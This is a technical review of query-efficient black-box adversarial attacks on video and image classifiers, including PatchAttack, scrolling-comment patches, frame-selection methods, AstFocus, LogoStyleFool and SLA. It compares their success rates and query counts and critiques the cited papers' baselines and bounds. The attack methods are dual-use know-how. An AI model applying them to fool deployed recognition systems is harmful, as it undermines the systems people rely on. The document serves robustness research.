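½ · [0.90 · 0.5 + (−0.90) · (−0.5)] = 0.45.

With a step size of 1, θ becomes 0.45 and the probability of the left rises from 50% to 61%.

Without a baseline, a single draw can move the policy the wrong way. Drawing only the left would change θ by −0.51 · 0.5 = −0.26 and lower the probability of the left, the better position, to 44%, because every reward here is negative. Drawing only the right would change θ by +1.15. The two changes average +0.45, so the policy would still improve in the long run, but with the baseline either draw alone changes θ by +0.45.

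### The policy network

If a patch can go in any of 100 rows and 100 columns and have any of 30 textures, there are 300,000 possible combinations. Three such patches have about 27 quadrillion combinations, too many for a table of probabilities, so most attackers use an LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the earlier items.

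The network first outputs a probability for each row, and the attacker samples one. The attacker feeds that row back into the network, which outputs a probability for each column given that row, and continues this way until the patch is complete. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. Its logarithm is the sum of the steps' log probabilities, so the attacker can use a single reward for the finished patch to adjust the probabilities at every step. The reward doesn't show which choices were good, so the attacker needs many samples to find out.

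If the attacker trains a new policy for each clip, the network doesn't need the clip as input, because it only has to learn which choices worked on that clip. A policy that can be reused on new clips must take the clip as input, and the attacker has to train it on other clips first, which may require additional queries.

### PatchAttack: textured patches on images

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, used this approach on still images, training new policies for each one. In the plain version, the attacker places three rectangles. Each takes four choices for the corners and, if the color may vary, three more for red, green and blue. The reward for an untargeted attack is

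ln(1 − c) − (area)/σ²,

where σ sets the penalty for covering more of the picture. A targeted attack replaces the first term with the logarithm of the confidence in the target label.

The textured version uses a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To build it, the researchers took ImageNet training images, masked the parts that mattered little for the label, and computed Gram matrices with a VGG network, as in style transfer. They grouped each class's matrices into 30 clusters and generated one texture from each cluster's center. For each patch, the attacker chooses the row and column in the picture, the texture, and the row and column at which to cut a square out of that texture. The patches have a fixed size, so the reward needs no area penalty. The attacker adds them one at a time, training a new policy for each, until the label changes or the number of patches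 reaches a limit.

These are the results for ResNet-50, with up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones.

| Patches | Untargeted area | Untargeted queries | Targeted success | Targeted area | Targeted queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three colored rectangles | 5.4% | 9,681 | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| Textured squares, 4% each | 5.1% | 1,137 | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |
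| Textured squares, 2% each | 3.1% | 983 | 97.6% | 7.8% | 15,728 |

All three untargeted versions reduced the network's accuracy to 0.3% or less. But the network was only 72.8% accurate on these images before the attack, and the images it already misclassified may have lowered the average number of queries.

Yang and colleagues also searched the same textures and positions with Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse trial to keep exploring. With the 4% squares, this sampling succeeded in 99.8% of targeted attacks, practically the same as reinforcement learning, but needed 14,345 queries instead of 8,643. It needed about three times as many queries as reinforcement learning in untargeted attacks. The high targeted success rate therefore comes from the textures, while reinforcement learning mainly reduces the number of queries.

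The dictionary requires training images for every target class. Jiang and colleagues object that an attacker can rarely get a black-box model's training data, which is why STDE doesn't use such a dictionary.

### Scrolling comments as patches

On some video sites, viewers' comments scroll across the picture. In *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2021) disguised their patches as such comments, reasoning that viewers are used to them. An image-captioning network writes the text from the clip's first frame. Four comments in small white type move one pixel left with each frame.

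The attacker chooses only a starting row, a starting column and an opacity of 50% to 100% for each comment, twelve numbers in all. The policy is an LSTM with a hidden state of 30 numbers. Its first input is always zero and its later inputs are the choices already made, so it never receives the clip and has to start afresh for each one. The reward is

ln(1 − c) − 0.001 · (overlap between comments),

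where the overlap is the shared area divided by the total area. The attack counts as a success only if the label changes and no comments overlap. The published update formula has no baseline, even though the rewards are never positive, but each update averages 500 draws, which reduces the noise. Each update therefore also takes 500 queries.

Chen and colleagues attacked two clips from every class of UCF-101 and HMDB-51. The target models were C3D, I3D-Slow (part of the SlowFast network) and LRCN, which runs an image network on each frame and combines the results with an LSTM. The last column of the table gives the success rate when the attacker placed the comments at random and used the same number of queries.

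| Victim and dataset | Success rate | Occluded area | Queries | Success rate, random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 90.1% | 7.5% | 4,273 | 68.8% |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 99.5% | 5.5% | 1,673 | 97.4% |
| I3D-Slow, UCF-101 | 96.5% | 5.8% | 1,673 | 89.6% |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 91.2% | 6.4% | 3,122 | 83.3% |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 99.0% | 4.8% | 980 | 93.9% |
| I3D-Slow, HMDB-51 | 99.0% | 4.8% | 949 | 98.0% |

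Learning helped most against C3D, the most accurate of the three victim models. Against the other two (the last two rows), which have accuracies of only 37.4% and 34.9%, the average attack took only about two batches of 500 queries, so many clips probably changed label before the policy had learned much.

Basin hopping, the search that Adv-watermark builds on, succeeded on 65.8% of UCF-101 clips against C3D and took 10,473 queries. The researchers also tried a single white square placed by reinforcement learning. It covered about twice the area of the comments and slightly outperformed them against two of the three victim models on HMDB-51. The comments' main advantage over the square is therefore that they cover less of the picture.

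The success rate against C3D on UCF-101 varies between experiments. It was 80.2% in a tuning run with the same settings on 101 clips. Cao and colleagues got 83% when they reran the attack for the LogoStyleFool paper, and Jiang and colleagues got 70.9%. All four experiments used different clips, and the reruns also differed in their query limits and trained models.

### Why comments rarely produce a chosen label

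Chen and colleagues report only untargeted attacks. Cao and colleagues adapted the method for targeted attacks and succeeded on 16% of UCF-101 clips against C3D and 14% against I3D, with about 33,000 queries on average. When the reward stopped improving, the victim model's confidence in the target label was usually still very low. Larger batches used more queries without raising the success rate much.

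They attribute this to a search space that is too limited. White text, like a ready-made logo, provides little evidence for any particular class, wherever the attacker puts it. A better policy can't make the attack succeed if no arrangement of the comments produces the target label.

Experiments with other patches support this. When Cao and colleagues extended PatchAttack to video with patches of plain color, it succeeded on 6% of targeted clips against C3D. In the comparison with STDE, where its patches contained target footage, it succeeded on 82%. But those patches covered 25% of the clip, while the plain ones covered about 6%, so the larger area may explain part of the difference.

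The shape of the comments also limits how well they work. Jiang and colleagues placed comments with the evolutionary search from STDE and let the comments cover 23.4% of the clip. White comments produced the target label on 17.8% of clips, and comments filled with target footage did so on 23.8%. Thin strips of footage may not show enough of an action for the classifier to recognize it.

In the untargeted version of this experiment, evolution succeeded on 65.3% of clips with an average of 1,229 queries, and reinforcement learning on 59.4% with 4,821. The victim model returned only labels, so a batch of 500 draws gave the attacker almost nothing to learn from if none of them changed the label.

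### Learning which frames to change

A 16-frame clip has 65,536 possible subsets of frames. *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Wei and Li, 2020) argues that this is too many for Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of every possible action. Its policy needs only 16 probabilities, one for including each frame. An LSTM computes them from a summary of each frame, reading the clip both forward and backward. The attacker draws a subset using these probabilities, then finds faint noise to add to the chosen frames with natural evolution strategies.

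The reward has three parts. Two of them favor frames that differ from one another and together represent the whole clip, and they require no queries. The third is

exp(−P/0.05),

where P is the average change per pixel value. This part barely penalizes queries. An attack that takes more than 15,000 still earns 99.9% of the reward, and only one that exceeds the limit of 30,000 gets −1. Computing it also requires a complete attack, so the attacker may spend thousands of queries on one update.

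The researchers call this attack SVA and train its policy on the clip under attack. In a variant, SVAL, they replace the third part with a term that fixes the share of frames to change. They train SVAL's policy on half of the videos and then reuse it. The training needs no queries to the victim, although they did use some to choose the share of frames. The table shows the success rate and average number of queries for untargeted attacks with SVA, SVAL and the heuristic attack, which ranks frames by a fixed rule.

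| Victim and dataset | Heuristic attack | SVA, learned on the clip | SVAL, learned beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 79%, 13,610 | 86%, 9,402 | 83%, 8,368 |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 49%, 9,460 | 63%, 6,132 | 68%, 4,132 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 78%, 11,871 | 98%, 24,949 | 94%, 10,728 |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 66%, 15,663 | 64%, 18,868 | 68%, 10,892 |

SVAL needed fewer queries than SVA in every row of the table, with similar success rates. Using the victim's responses to choose frames, as Yan and colleagues advocate, therefore saved no queries here, but it did help reduce the average change to the clip in three of the four cases.

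Even that benefit comes partly from averaging over unaltered frames. In a test on 20 clips, choosing frames lowered the average change from 6.50 to 1.86 on a scale of 255. But the attack left 74.65% of the frames untouched, which by itself would have reduced the average to 1.65. The altered frames changed slightly more than before, by about 7.3 on average. Altering equally few frames chosen at random would have been a useful control.

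Wang, Sha and Yang (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, instead removed the perturbation from one frame at a time. Like the heuristic attack, their attack starts with the difference between the original clip and a clip of another class, limited to the salient parts of each frame. The attacker picks a frame to restore and queries the victim model. The reward is 1 if the label is still wrong and 0 if restoring the frame brings back the correct label, which ends the search. Picking a frame that is already restored also ends the search and gives a reward of −1. The Sign-OPT optimizer, which needs only labels, then shrinks the remaining perturbation.

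The policy is a convolutional network that takes the difference between the two clips as input. The researchers train it on random pairs of clips with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a successor to REINFORCE that limits how much one update can change the probabilities. They reuse the policy unchanged for untargeted attacks and train it a little further on each clip for targeted ones.

In untargeted attacks against C3D on UCF-101, the learned attack averaged 4,173 queries, compared with 49,649 for the heuristic attack. Most of the difference comes from the learned attack's newer optimizer, Sign-OPT, which needed only 13,306 queries without any selection. The heuristic attack builds on an older optimizer called OPT. For a fairer comparison, the table compares each attack with its own optimizer alone, which changes every pixel.

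| Victim and dataset | Fixed rule, untargeted | Fixed rule, targeted | Learned, untargeted | Learned, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | −9% | +59% | −69% | −59% |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | +5% | +23% | −55% | −43% |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | +36% | +134% | −38% | −34% |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | +18% | +120% | −39% | −35% |

Selection by a fixed rule increased the number of queries in seven of eight cases, while learned selection reduced it in all eight. These figures exclude the queries used to train the policy and include the effect of the salient regions, which both attacks use. In untargeted attacks, the learned method still used about 40% of its queries to choose frames and a starting clip.

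### Choosing frames and regions together

The best frame to change may depend on which region of it the attacker can alter. Wei, Wang and Yan (2023) therefore trained two policies together in *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos*, one to choose frames and one to choose regions. Their attack, AstFocus, restarts both policies for each clip and updates them at every step.

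In each step, the attacker samples a set of frames and one square of 65 by 65 pixels in each frame. The attacker then uses 60 noisy copies to estimate a gradient for the selected pixels, changes those pixels slightly and queries the victim. The result is a reward for both policies, so an update takes dozens of queries instead of a complete attack.

The shared reward is the relative increase in exp(p′ − p), where p is the confidence in the correct label and p′ is the confidence in its strongest rival (or in the target label, for a targeted attack). Like LogoStyleFool's targeted attack, this requires more information than the stated threat model allows, which is only the top label and its confidence. Other rewards favor regions that contain whole objects, few frames, and frames that represent the clip well.

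Wei and colleagues compared AstFocus with a version that selects frames and regions at random in every step. They ran untargeted attacks on C3D using 20 clips from HMDB-51.

| What the attacker changes | Success rate | Queries | Average change (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | 73.3% | 3,662 | 6.37 |
| Random frames and regions | 86.7% | 2,632 | 3.62 |
| Learned, shared reward only | 76.7% | 3,780 | 3.62 |
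| Learned, shared reward and objects | 91.7% | 2,690 | 3.58 |
| Learned, all rewards | 100% | 2,227 | 3.35 |

Random selection alone provided about 70% of the reduction in queries, 90% of the reduction in average change and half of the gain in success rate. When the policies learned only from the victim's responses, they did worse than random selection. They became clearly better only after the researchers added rewards based on their own assumptions about which frames and regions matter. So the learned selection still depends on rules like those in the heuristic attack, although the rules influence the policy instead of fixing the choice. With only 20 clips, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

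The team also compared AstFocus with earlier attacks, allowing up to 15,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted ones. The averages include failed attacks. The ranges below cover four victim models on both UCF-101 and HMDB-51.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Untargeted queries | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD, every frame | 72–92% | 1,818–5,442 | 36–64% |
| Heuristic attack, fixed rule | 30–58% | 9,094–14,160 | none within the limit |
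| Yan and colleagues, learned frames | 42–74% | 6,244–9,507 | none within the limit |
| Wang and colleagues, learned frames | 62–93% | 3,504–7,279 | 22–60% |
| AstFocus, learned frames and regions | 90–100% | 1,138–4,224 | 74–100% |

All three learned methods did better than the fixed rule. But V-BAD, which changes every frame, also did better than the fixed rule and the attack by Yan and colleagues, so selecting frames does not guarantee an efficient attack. The comparison may also understate how well two of the competing attacks perform. Wei and colleagues ran the attack by Yan and colleagues with an already trained policy, and they rebuilt the attack by Wang and colleagues from its description because no code was available.

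### Training one policy for many clips

Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on 70% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The attacker chooses frames, then a large block in each frame, then a small cell within that block, and adds a distortion of fixed strength (random noise, blur or dead pixels) to the cell. It repeats this, without estimating a gradient, until the label changes, then removes every unnecessary distortion. The rewards resemble those of AstFocus, with an extra one for regions that contain motion.

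With dead pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries, the untargeted attack achieved the following results.

| Victim | UCF-101 success | UCF-101 queries | HMDB-51 success | HMDB-51 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 94% | 306 | 90% | 600 |
| TSN | 96% | 373 | 98% | 238 |
| C3D | 81% | 2,602 | 99% | 378 |
| SlowFast | 94% | 419 | 99% | 203 |

AstFocus needed between 1,138 and 4,224 queries against the same four architectures. Ramesh Babu and colleagues appear to have copied the results for AstFocus and most other rivals from the AstFocus paper, where the limit was 15,000 queries, so the conditions weren't quite the same. Their attack also had a smaller average change per pixel than AstFocus in most cases, but a few dead pixels can be easier to see than faint noise with a higher average.

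Some of the paper's other numbers look unreliable. On HMDB-51, the average changes for TSM and C3D are identical to three decimal places for all three distortions, which suggests a copying error. The researchers also say that larger cells need fewer queries, but their table shows this in only four of eight comparisons.

The six papers train their policies in different ways.

| Attack | What the attacker draws from the policy | Where the policy learns |
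|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack | Position, and size and color or texture | Afresh for each image |
| Scrolling comments | Position and opacity | Afresh for each clip |
| SVA | Frames | On the clip under attack |
| SVAL | Frames | On other clips, then reused |
| Wang and colleagues | Frames to restore | On other clips, then reused (untargeted) or trained further (targeted) |
| AstFocus | Frames and regions | Afresh for each clip |
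| Ramesh Babu and colleagues | Frames and regions | On other clips, then reused |

When a policy is reused across clips, the average number of queries per clip can leave out a large share of the queries, those used to train the policy. Wang and colleagues report these separately, at about 17,600 for untargeted attacks and 30,100 for targeted ones. Compared with Sign-OPT alone, their untargeted attack saves enough queries to offset the training after 2 to 11 clips, depending on the victim and dataset, and their targeted attack does so after 2 to 4, so an attacker with a single clip would use fewer queries without the policy.

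Ramesh Babu and colleagues don't report how many queries their training took. The training share of UCF-101 contains about 9,300 clips, so if training used only 100 queries per clip, it would have taken about 930,000 queries. On that dataset, the dead-pixel attack uses on average about 1,280 fewer queries per clip than AstFocus, so an attacker would have to attack roughly 730 clips to save as many queries as the training used.

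## Stylized logos: choosing style, position and size together

LogoStyleFool adds a patch that is meant to contain evidence for the target class, which scrolling comments lack. The attacker makes images that the victim model assigns to the target class, then transfers their style to ordinary logos. A policy chooses the logo, style, size and position together, and the attacker then uses a final series of queries to adjust the logo's pixels. *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) keeps these three stages in its stylized logo attack (SLA) but changes how the attacker searches for pixel values.

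### Style images made for the victim

StyleFool takes its styles from real videos. In LogoStyleFool, the attacker instead starts with a small image of random colors, enlarges it to the size of the frame and submits it to the victim classifier as a motionless clip. The attacker then changes the small image step by step until the classifier assigns the clip the target label.

The steps follow SimBA, the method in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019). The attacker picks a random direction from a fixed set, such as a single color value of a single pixel, and adds a small amount. If the victim's confidence changes in the desired direction, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries subtracting the same amount, and drops the direction if that fails too. The second query is needed only when the first fails, so an update took 1.4 to 1.5 queries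 on average in tests on images.

LogoStyleFool doesn't limit how much the style image may change, because nobody will see it. The attacker makes five style images, each from a different random start. For a targeted attack, this took about 2,500 queries per clip in a tuning run on 20 UCF-101 clips against C3D. For an untargeted attack, a style image only needs to get a label other than the clip's correct one, and an image of random colors almost always does. The reported average is 1.1 queries, apparently per image, since checking five images takes at least five queries.

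The logos come from a public collection of more than 600,000, each 32 by 32 pixels. Cao and colleagues removed logos with transparent pixels or large white areas, where style transfer leaves odd colors, and randomly chose 100 of the rest. Applying five styles to each gives 500 stylized logos per clip. The style transfer uses the content, style and smoothness losses from StyleFool but needs no temporal loss, because the logo stays the same in every frame.

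The evidence for the target class may not survive this step, because the style loss discards layout and the victim model's label for a style image may depend on where its colors are.

### Five choices and one reward

The policy is an LSTM like the one that places scrolling comments. It chooses a row, a column, a size, a logo and a style, in that order. The logo can be 24, 26, 28, 30 or 32 pixels wide. In a 112 × 112 pixel frame, the smallest size has 89 × 89 = 7,921 possible positions and the largest has 81 × 81 = 6,561. The five sizes have 36,165 positions in total, so 100 logos and five styles give about 18 million combinations.

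For a targeted attack, the reward is

R = log p(y_t|x) − 0.004 · A − 0.2 · D,

where x is the clip with the logo pasted in, A is the logo's area in pixels, and D is the distance in pixels from the logo to the nearest corner of the frame. An untargeted attack replaces the first term with log(1 − p(y₀|x)). The two penalties keep the logo small and away from the action.

Because the reward uses a logarithm, each penalty corresponds to a factor by which the target label's probability must rise to offset it. The table compares four logos with the one that has the lowest penalty.

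| Logo | Area penalty | Corner penalty | Rise in target probability that repays the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 pixels wide, in a corner | 2.30 | 0 | – |
| 32 pixels wide, in a corner | 4.10 | 0 | 6 times |
| 24 pixels wide, 10 pixels from a corner | 2.30 | 2.00 | 7.4 times |
| 32 pixels wide, in the center | 4.10 | 11.31 | about 490,000 times |

Growing the logo from 24 to 32 pixels lowers the reward by 1.79, and it takes a sixfold rise in the target probability to offset this. A rise from 0.001 to 0.006 is enough, though neither value is close to changing the label, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.9 falls short even though it makes the target label the winner. The reward contains no bonus for success, so it can be higher for a small logo that fails than for a larger one that works. An attacker can stop as soon as any trial succeeds, but until then the policy learns from these rewards.

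In untargeted attacks, the larger logo is justified even less often, because 1 − p(y₀|x) has to rise sixfold and can't exceed 1. If the classifier's confidence in the correct label is already below 83% with the small logo, no improvement can offset the larger area.

In the tuning runs, this stage took roughly 500 queries per clip for untargeted attacks and 1,700 for targeted ones. With batches of 30 and 50 draws, that allows about 17 and 34 policy updates. If the draws stayed evenly distributed, each of the 100 logos would come up about 5 times in an untargeted attack and 17 times in a targeted one, each time with a different position, size and style. This is very little evidence for telling good logos from bad ones.

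The penalties for size and distance from the corner are much easier to learn, but the attacker can calculate them without any queries. Allowing only the four corners from the start would reduce the 18 million combinations to 10,000.

### Refining the logo's pixels

The third stage uses SimBA again, now inside the logo and with cosine waves as directions instead of single pixels. Guo and colleagues had found that adding a low-frequency wave to an image or subtracting it, whichever worked better, lowered the victim's confidence for 98% of the waves, compared with 73% of single pixels. SimBA uses each direction once, but Cao and colleagues found that a single pass rarely produced the target label on video, so LogoStyleFool's attacker goes through the directions repeatedly. One version of the attack limits the largest change to any value to 0.1, and the other measures the change only by its Euclidean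 length.

Refinement uses most of the queries. In the tuning run with the chosen step size of 0.2, a targeted attack used about 2,600 queries for the style images, 1,500 for the policy and 23,700 for refinement.

Refinement also accounts for most of the targeted successes. Across C3D and I3D on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, the two versions of LogoStyleFool succeeded on 5% to 18% of clips in targeted attacks before refinement and on 31% to 73% after it. In untargeted attacks, they succeeded on 79% to 96% of clips before refinement and on 92% to 100% after it. The policy alone therefore usually finds a logo that produces some wrong label, but rarely one that produces a chosen label.

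### What the perturbation bounds guarantee

Cao and colleagues also present two theorems, which they say assure the video's naturalness and temporal consistency. Let K be the number of refinement steps and ρ the logo's width divided by the frame's width. The first theorem says that no value in the logo changes by more than

0.1 · ρ · √K

in the version with the 0.1 limit. For a logo 24 pixels wide and 1,000 steps, this is 0.1 × 0.214 × 31.6, or about 0.68. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the theorem permits a change of two thirds of the full range. After about 2,200 steps the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing, and targeted attacks typically take thousands of steps.

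Another problem with the proof is that the supplement describes the 0.1 limit in two ways. In the text, the attacker trims the whole perturbation to 0.1 after each update, so 0.1 is the real guarantee and the theorem's bound is looser after about 20 steps. In the proof, the attacker trims each step separately before adding the steps. This trimming never takes effect, because a step of size 0.2 spread over a wave as large as the frame changes no value by more than about 0.004. Many waves can also peak at the same pixel, where their sum grows in proportion to K, not √K. The bound shouldn't include the factor ρ either, since restricting a change to the logo doesn't shrink the largest change inside it.

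The second theorem limits the Euclidean length of the refinement to 0.2 · ρ · √K. Guo and colleagues had proved a bound of the step size times √K for whole images, which follows from Pythagoras's theorem because the waves are perpendicular. Cao and colleagues derive the same bound and multiply it by ρ because only the logo changes. Multiplying by ρ would be right if every wave spread its change evenly over the frame, but slow waves are strongest at the corners, where the reward puts the logo. For the slowest diagonal wave and a 24-pixel logo in a corner, one step has length 0.074 inside the logo, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.043.

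The refinement's reported average length in targeted attacks, 10.89, also seems to exceed this bound. Even if we assume the largest logo and count every query in the slowest setting (33,013 on average) as a step, the bound would be only 10.4. The average length may include failed attacks, which could have run longer. The original bound, without ρ, would be 36, well above the reported average.

The measured lengths better indicate what a viewer sees. For a logo of average size in a 16-frame clip, a length of 10.89 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.06 per value. The average length in untargeted attacks was 1.17, which corresponds to about 0.006 per value. Refinement therefore alters the logo moderately at most. Neither theorem limits the much larger change from pasting in the logo, and neither depends on frame order, so they can't guarantee temporal consistency.

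### SLA: squares instead of waves

SLA replaces SimBA in the first and third stages with a search adapted from *Square Attack* (2019). At each step, the attacker picks a small square of pixels at random, tries making it lighter and darker by a fixed amount, and keeps the better result if it improves on the best score so far. The size of the squares follows a preset schedule. In the third stage, the attacker makes the same change in every frame, so a 32-pixel logo has 3,072 values to set. In LogoStyleFool, where the frames can differ, the same logo has 49,152 values across a 16-frame clip. SLA uses 80 logos instead of LogoStyleFool's 100, and its reward has the same form.

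In the 2026 version of their paper, Tang and colleagues attacked 100 clips from each of four datasets. The figures in parentheses are success rates before the last stage.

| Victim and dataset | Targeted success | Targeted queries | Untargeted success | Untargeted queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 65% (11%) | 9,288 | 96% (80%) | 3,314 |
| I3D, UCF-101 | 55% (8%) | 10,444 | 97% (88%) | 3,090 |
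| C3D, HMDB-51 | 76% (14%) | 7,124 | 98% (88%) | 1,624 |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 66% (13%) | 11,510 | 100% (96%) | 625 |
| C3D, Kinetics-400 | 39% (5%) | 17,641 | 97% (87%) | 1,552 |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 33% (7%) | 10,922 | 95% (83%) | 3,680 |
| C3D, Kinetics-700 | 54% (6%) | 18,054 | 98% (89%) | 1,616 |
| I3D, Kinetics-700 | 35% (10%) | 11,391 | 96% (85%) | 3,863 |

They also reran LogoStyleFool on the same datasets. Averaged over the eight settings, its targeted attacks succeeded on 32% of clips and SLA's on 53%. Before refinement, the last stage, the averages were 7% and 9%. Nearly all of SLA's advantage appears during refinement, so the new way of making style images contributes little by itself, unless it gives refinement a better starting point.

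The two teams draw opposite conclusions about changing many pixels at once. In one variant of LogoStyleFool, the attacker changed 16 values at a time, one in every frame. Targeted success was only 19%, and refinement took more than 53,000 queries. Cao and colleagues attribute this to changing the values simultaneously, which doesn't account for how pixels influence one another. Tang and colleagues credit SLA's improvement partly to the larger region it changes at each step.

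Both can be right if it matters which pixels change together. In V-BAD, compact blocks worked better than randomly scattered groups of the same size, and SLA's squares are also compact. Repeating each change in every frame may also help, as it does when gradients are similar across frames. Testing a version of SLA with squares that differ between frames would show how much compactness and repetition each contribute.

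### Removing the parts one at a time

Both teams tested variants of their attacks against C3D on UCF-101. The table gives the success rate and average number of queries for each variant that both tested.

| Variant | LogoStyleFool, targeted | SLA, targeted | LogoStyleFool, untargeted | SLA, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 58%, 26,003 | 65%, 9,288 | 98%, 3,463 | 96%, 3,314 |
| Random style images | 29%, 42,250 | 31%, 15,972 | 96%, 1,195 | 92%, 2,738 |
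| Style images that start as one solid color | 32%, 46,184 | 36%, 13,969 | 82%, 6,908 | 87%, 5,652 |
| No area penalty | 55%, 24,554 | 58%, 11,936 | 98%, 538 | 90%, 4,223 |
| No corner penalty | 53%, 29,086 | 62%, 10,808 | 97%, 806 | 90%, 4,116 |

(The LogoStyleFool paper gives 505 queries for the last untargeted variant, but its three stages add up to 806.)

Using random style images halves the targeted success rate of both attacks, which is the clearest evidence that the first stage matters. Some information about the target class seems to remain after the layout is lost. However, neither team tried pasting the style image itself into the frame, so it isn't known whether style transfer helps the attack or only makes the patch look like a logo.

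In untargeted attacks, random style images reportedly cut the average number of queries by 65% for LogoStyleFool and 17% for SLA, with slightly lower success rates. Both teams recommend them for such attacks, reasoning that random images already mislead the classifier. But the first stage takes only about one query in an untargeted attack, because it accepts nearly every random image as it is. Skipping that stage should therefore change almost nothing, unless the teams drew the random images for this variant differently.

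Differences between runs more likely explain the large drop in queries for LogoStyleFool. Two other variants changed only the attack's last stage, yet they used about 390 queries in the unchanged first two stages, compared with 934 in the main experiment. The clips used to test the variants may have been easier.

The penalties make the logo less prominent. Logos with random sizes and positions would average 792 pixels in area and lie about 32 pixels from the nearest corner. With the penalties, LogoStyleFool's logos in targeted attacks averaged 647 pixels in area and 13.6 pixels from the nearest corner. Without the area penalty, the average area rose to 977 pixels, close to the maximum of 1,024. Without the corner penalty, the average distance rose to 37 pixels, only slightly more than for random placement. The victim's answers therefore pushed the policy strongly toward larger logos but only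 weakly toward the center.

Removing either penalty raised LogoStyleFool's targeted success in the first two stages from 8% to 17% or 19%, but refinement made up the difference when both penalties were kept. Removing them from SLA brought no such gain. The SLA paper is inconsistent about the size of its targeted logos. Its discussion of the variants gives an average area of 853 pixels, or 6.8% of the frame, while its main results give 4.88%, or about 612 pixels.

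LogoStyleFool depends on repeated passes in its last stage, and targeted success fell to 27% with a single pass. A similar test of SLA is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues describe a variant that changes each pixel in a random direction instead of one guided by the victim's scores, yet it still raised targeted success from 7% to 57% during refinement. Random changes alone are unlikely to do that, so the variant probably still kept changes that helped and rejected the others, as random search does.

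### What does reinforcement learning add?

Neither team tested its attack without the policy. The simplest control would draw the same number of combinations of logo, style, size and position at random and pass the best one on to refinement. This control is stronger than it sounds, because 500 random draws have a 92% chance of including at least one of the best 0.5% of all combinations, whether there are 10,000 combinations or 18 million.

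Earlier attacks offer some evidence that learning helps. A learned policy placed scrolling comments better than random placement did, and learning reduced the number of queries in PatchAttack. But Croce and colleagues found that random search did much better when they compared their random-search method, Sparse-RS, with PatchAttack, using one patch of the same size on each image. In untargeted attacks on two image classifiers, PatchAttack succeeded on 46% and 49% of images, while Sparse-RS succeeded on about 80% or more. In targeted attacks, PatchAttack succeeded on only 5% and 6%, while Sparse-RS succeeded on more than 55%.

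Those results don't isolate the effect of learning, because PatchAttack has to cut its patch from a fixed set of textures, while Sparse-RS can recolor every pixel. PatchAttack also normally adds several patches. In Yang and colleagues' tests, targeted patches covered 10% of the image on average. Tang and colleagues misreport that 10% as the targeted success rate, which makes reinforcement learning look much worse at targeted attacks than it was.

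On video, Sparse-RS is the strongest competitor to the stylized logos. Cao and colleagues report in the LogoStyleFool supplement that it succeeded on 76% of clips with an average of 4,273 queries, and that both figures are better than their own. They must mean targeted attacks, since untargeted LogoStyleFool succeeds on more than 76% of clips. In the SLA experiments, Sparse-RS reached 57% against C3D on UCF-101. These are the targeted success rates and average queries from the SLA experiments.

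| Victim and dataset | Sparse-RS | LogoStyleFool | SLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 57%, 14,013 | 44%, 22,994 | 65%, 9,288 |
| I3D, UCF-101 | 53%, 13,961 | 37%, 20,316 | 55%, 10,444 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 71%, 11,045 | 46%, 18,201 | 76%, 7,124 |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 74%, 8,217 | 43%, 20,613 | 66%, 11,510 |
| C3D, Kinetics-400 | 59%, 14,971 | 22%, 21,093 | 39%, 17,641 |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 31%, 22,724 | 20%, 23,603 | 33%, 10,922 |
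| C3D, Kinetics-700 | 54%, 13,422 | 24%, 21,733 | 54%, 18,054 |
| I3D, Kinetics-700 | 34%, 23,557 | 22%, 24,652 | 35%, 11,391 |

Sparse-RS, a plain random search with no logos, styles or policy, was more successful than LogoStyleFool at producing a chosen label and used fewer queries in all eight settings. Its average success rate was about the same as that of SLA, the best stylized-logo attack (54% compared with 53%), though SLA used fewer queries in five of the eight settings.

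In untargeted attacks, SLA had an average success rate of 97%, compared with 84% for Sparse-RS. The gap may be due to how long Sparse-RS was allowed to run. Against C3D on Kinetics-400, its targeted attacks succeeded on 59% of clips and its untargeted attacks on only 64%. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so the untargeted rate should be much higher with a similar number of queries. Sparse-RS averaged only 198 queries in untargeted attacks, which suggests that many runs stopped early.

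Both teams answer that Sparse-RS patches look unnatural. The patches consist of disorderly, brightly colored squares, while a stylized logo in a corner resembles something viewers expect to see on a video. Tang and colleagues report a structural similarity to the original clip of 0.81 to 0.84 for targeted SLA and 0.72 to 0.76 for Sparse-RS. It is plausible that SLA scores higher, but the values themselves are puzzling. This measure is usually averaged over small windows, so changing 5% of the frame should leave it near 0.9 or higher. Either the team computed it differently, or something else, such as video compression, altered the rest of the picture.

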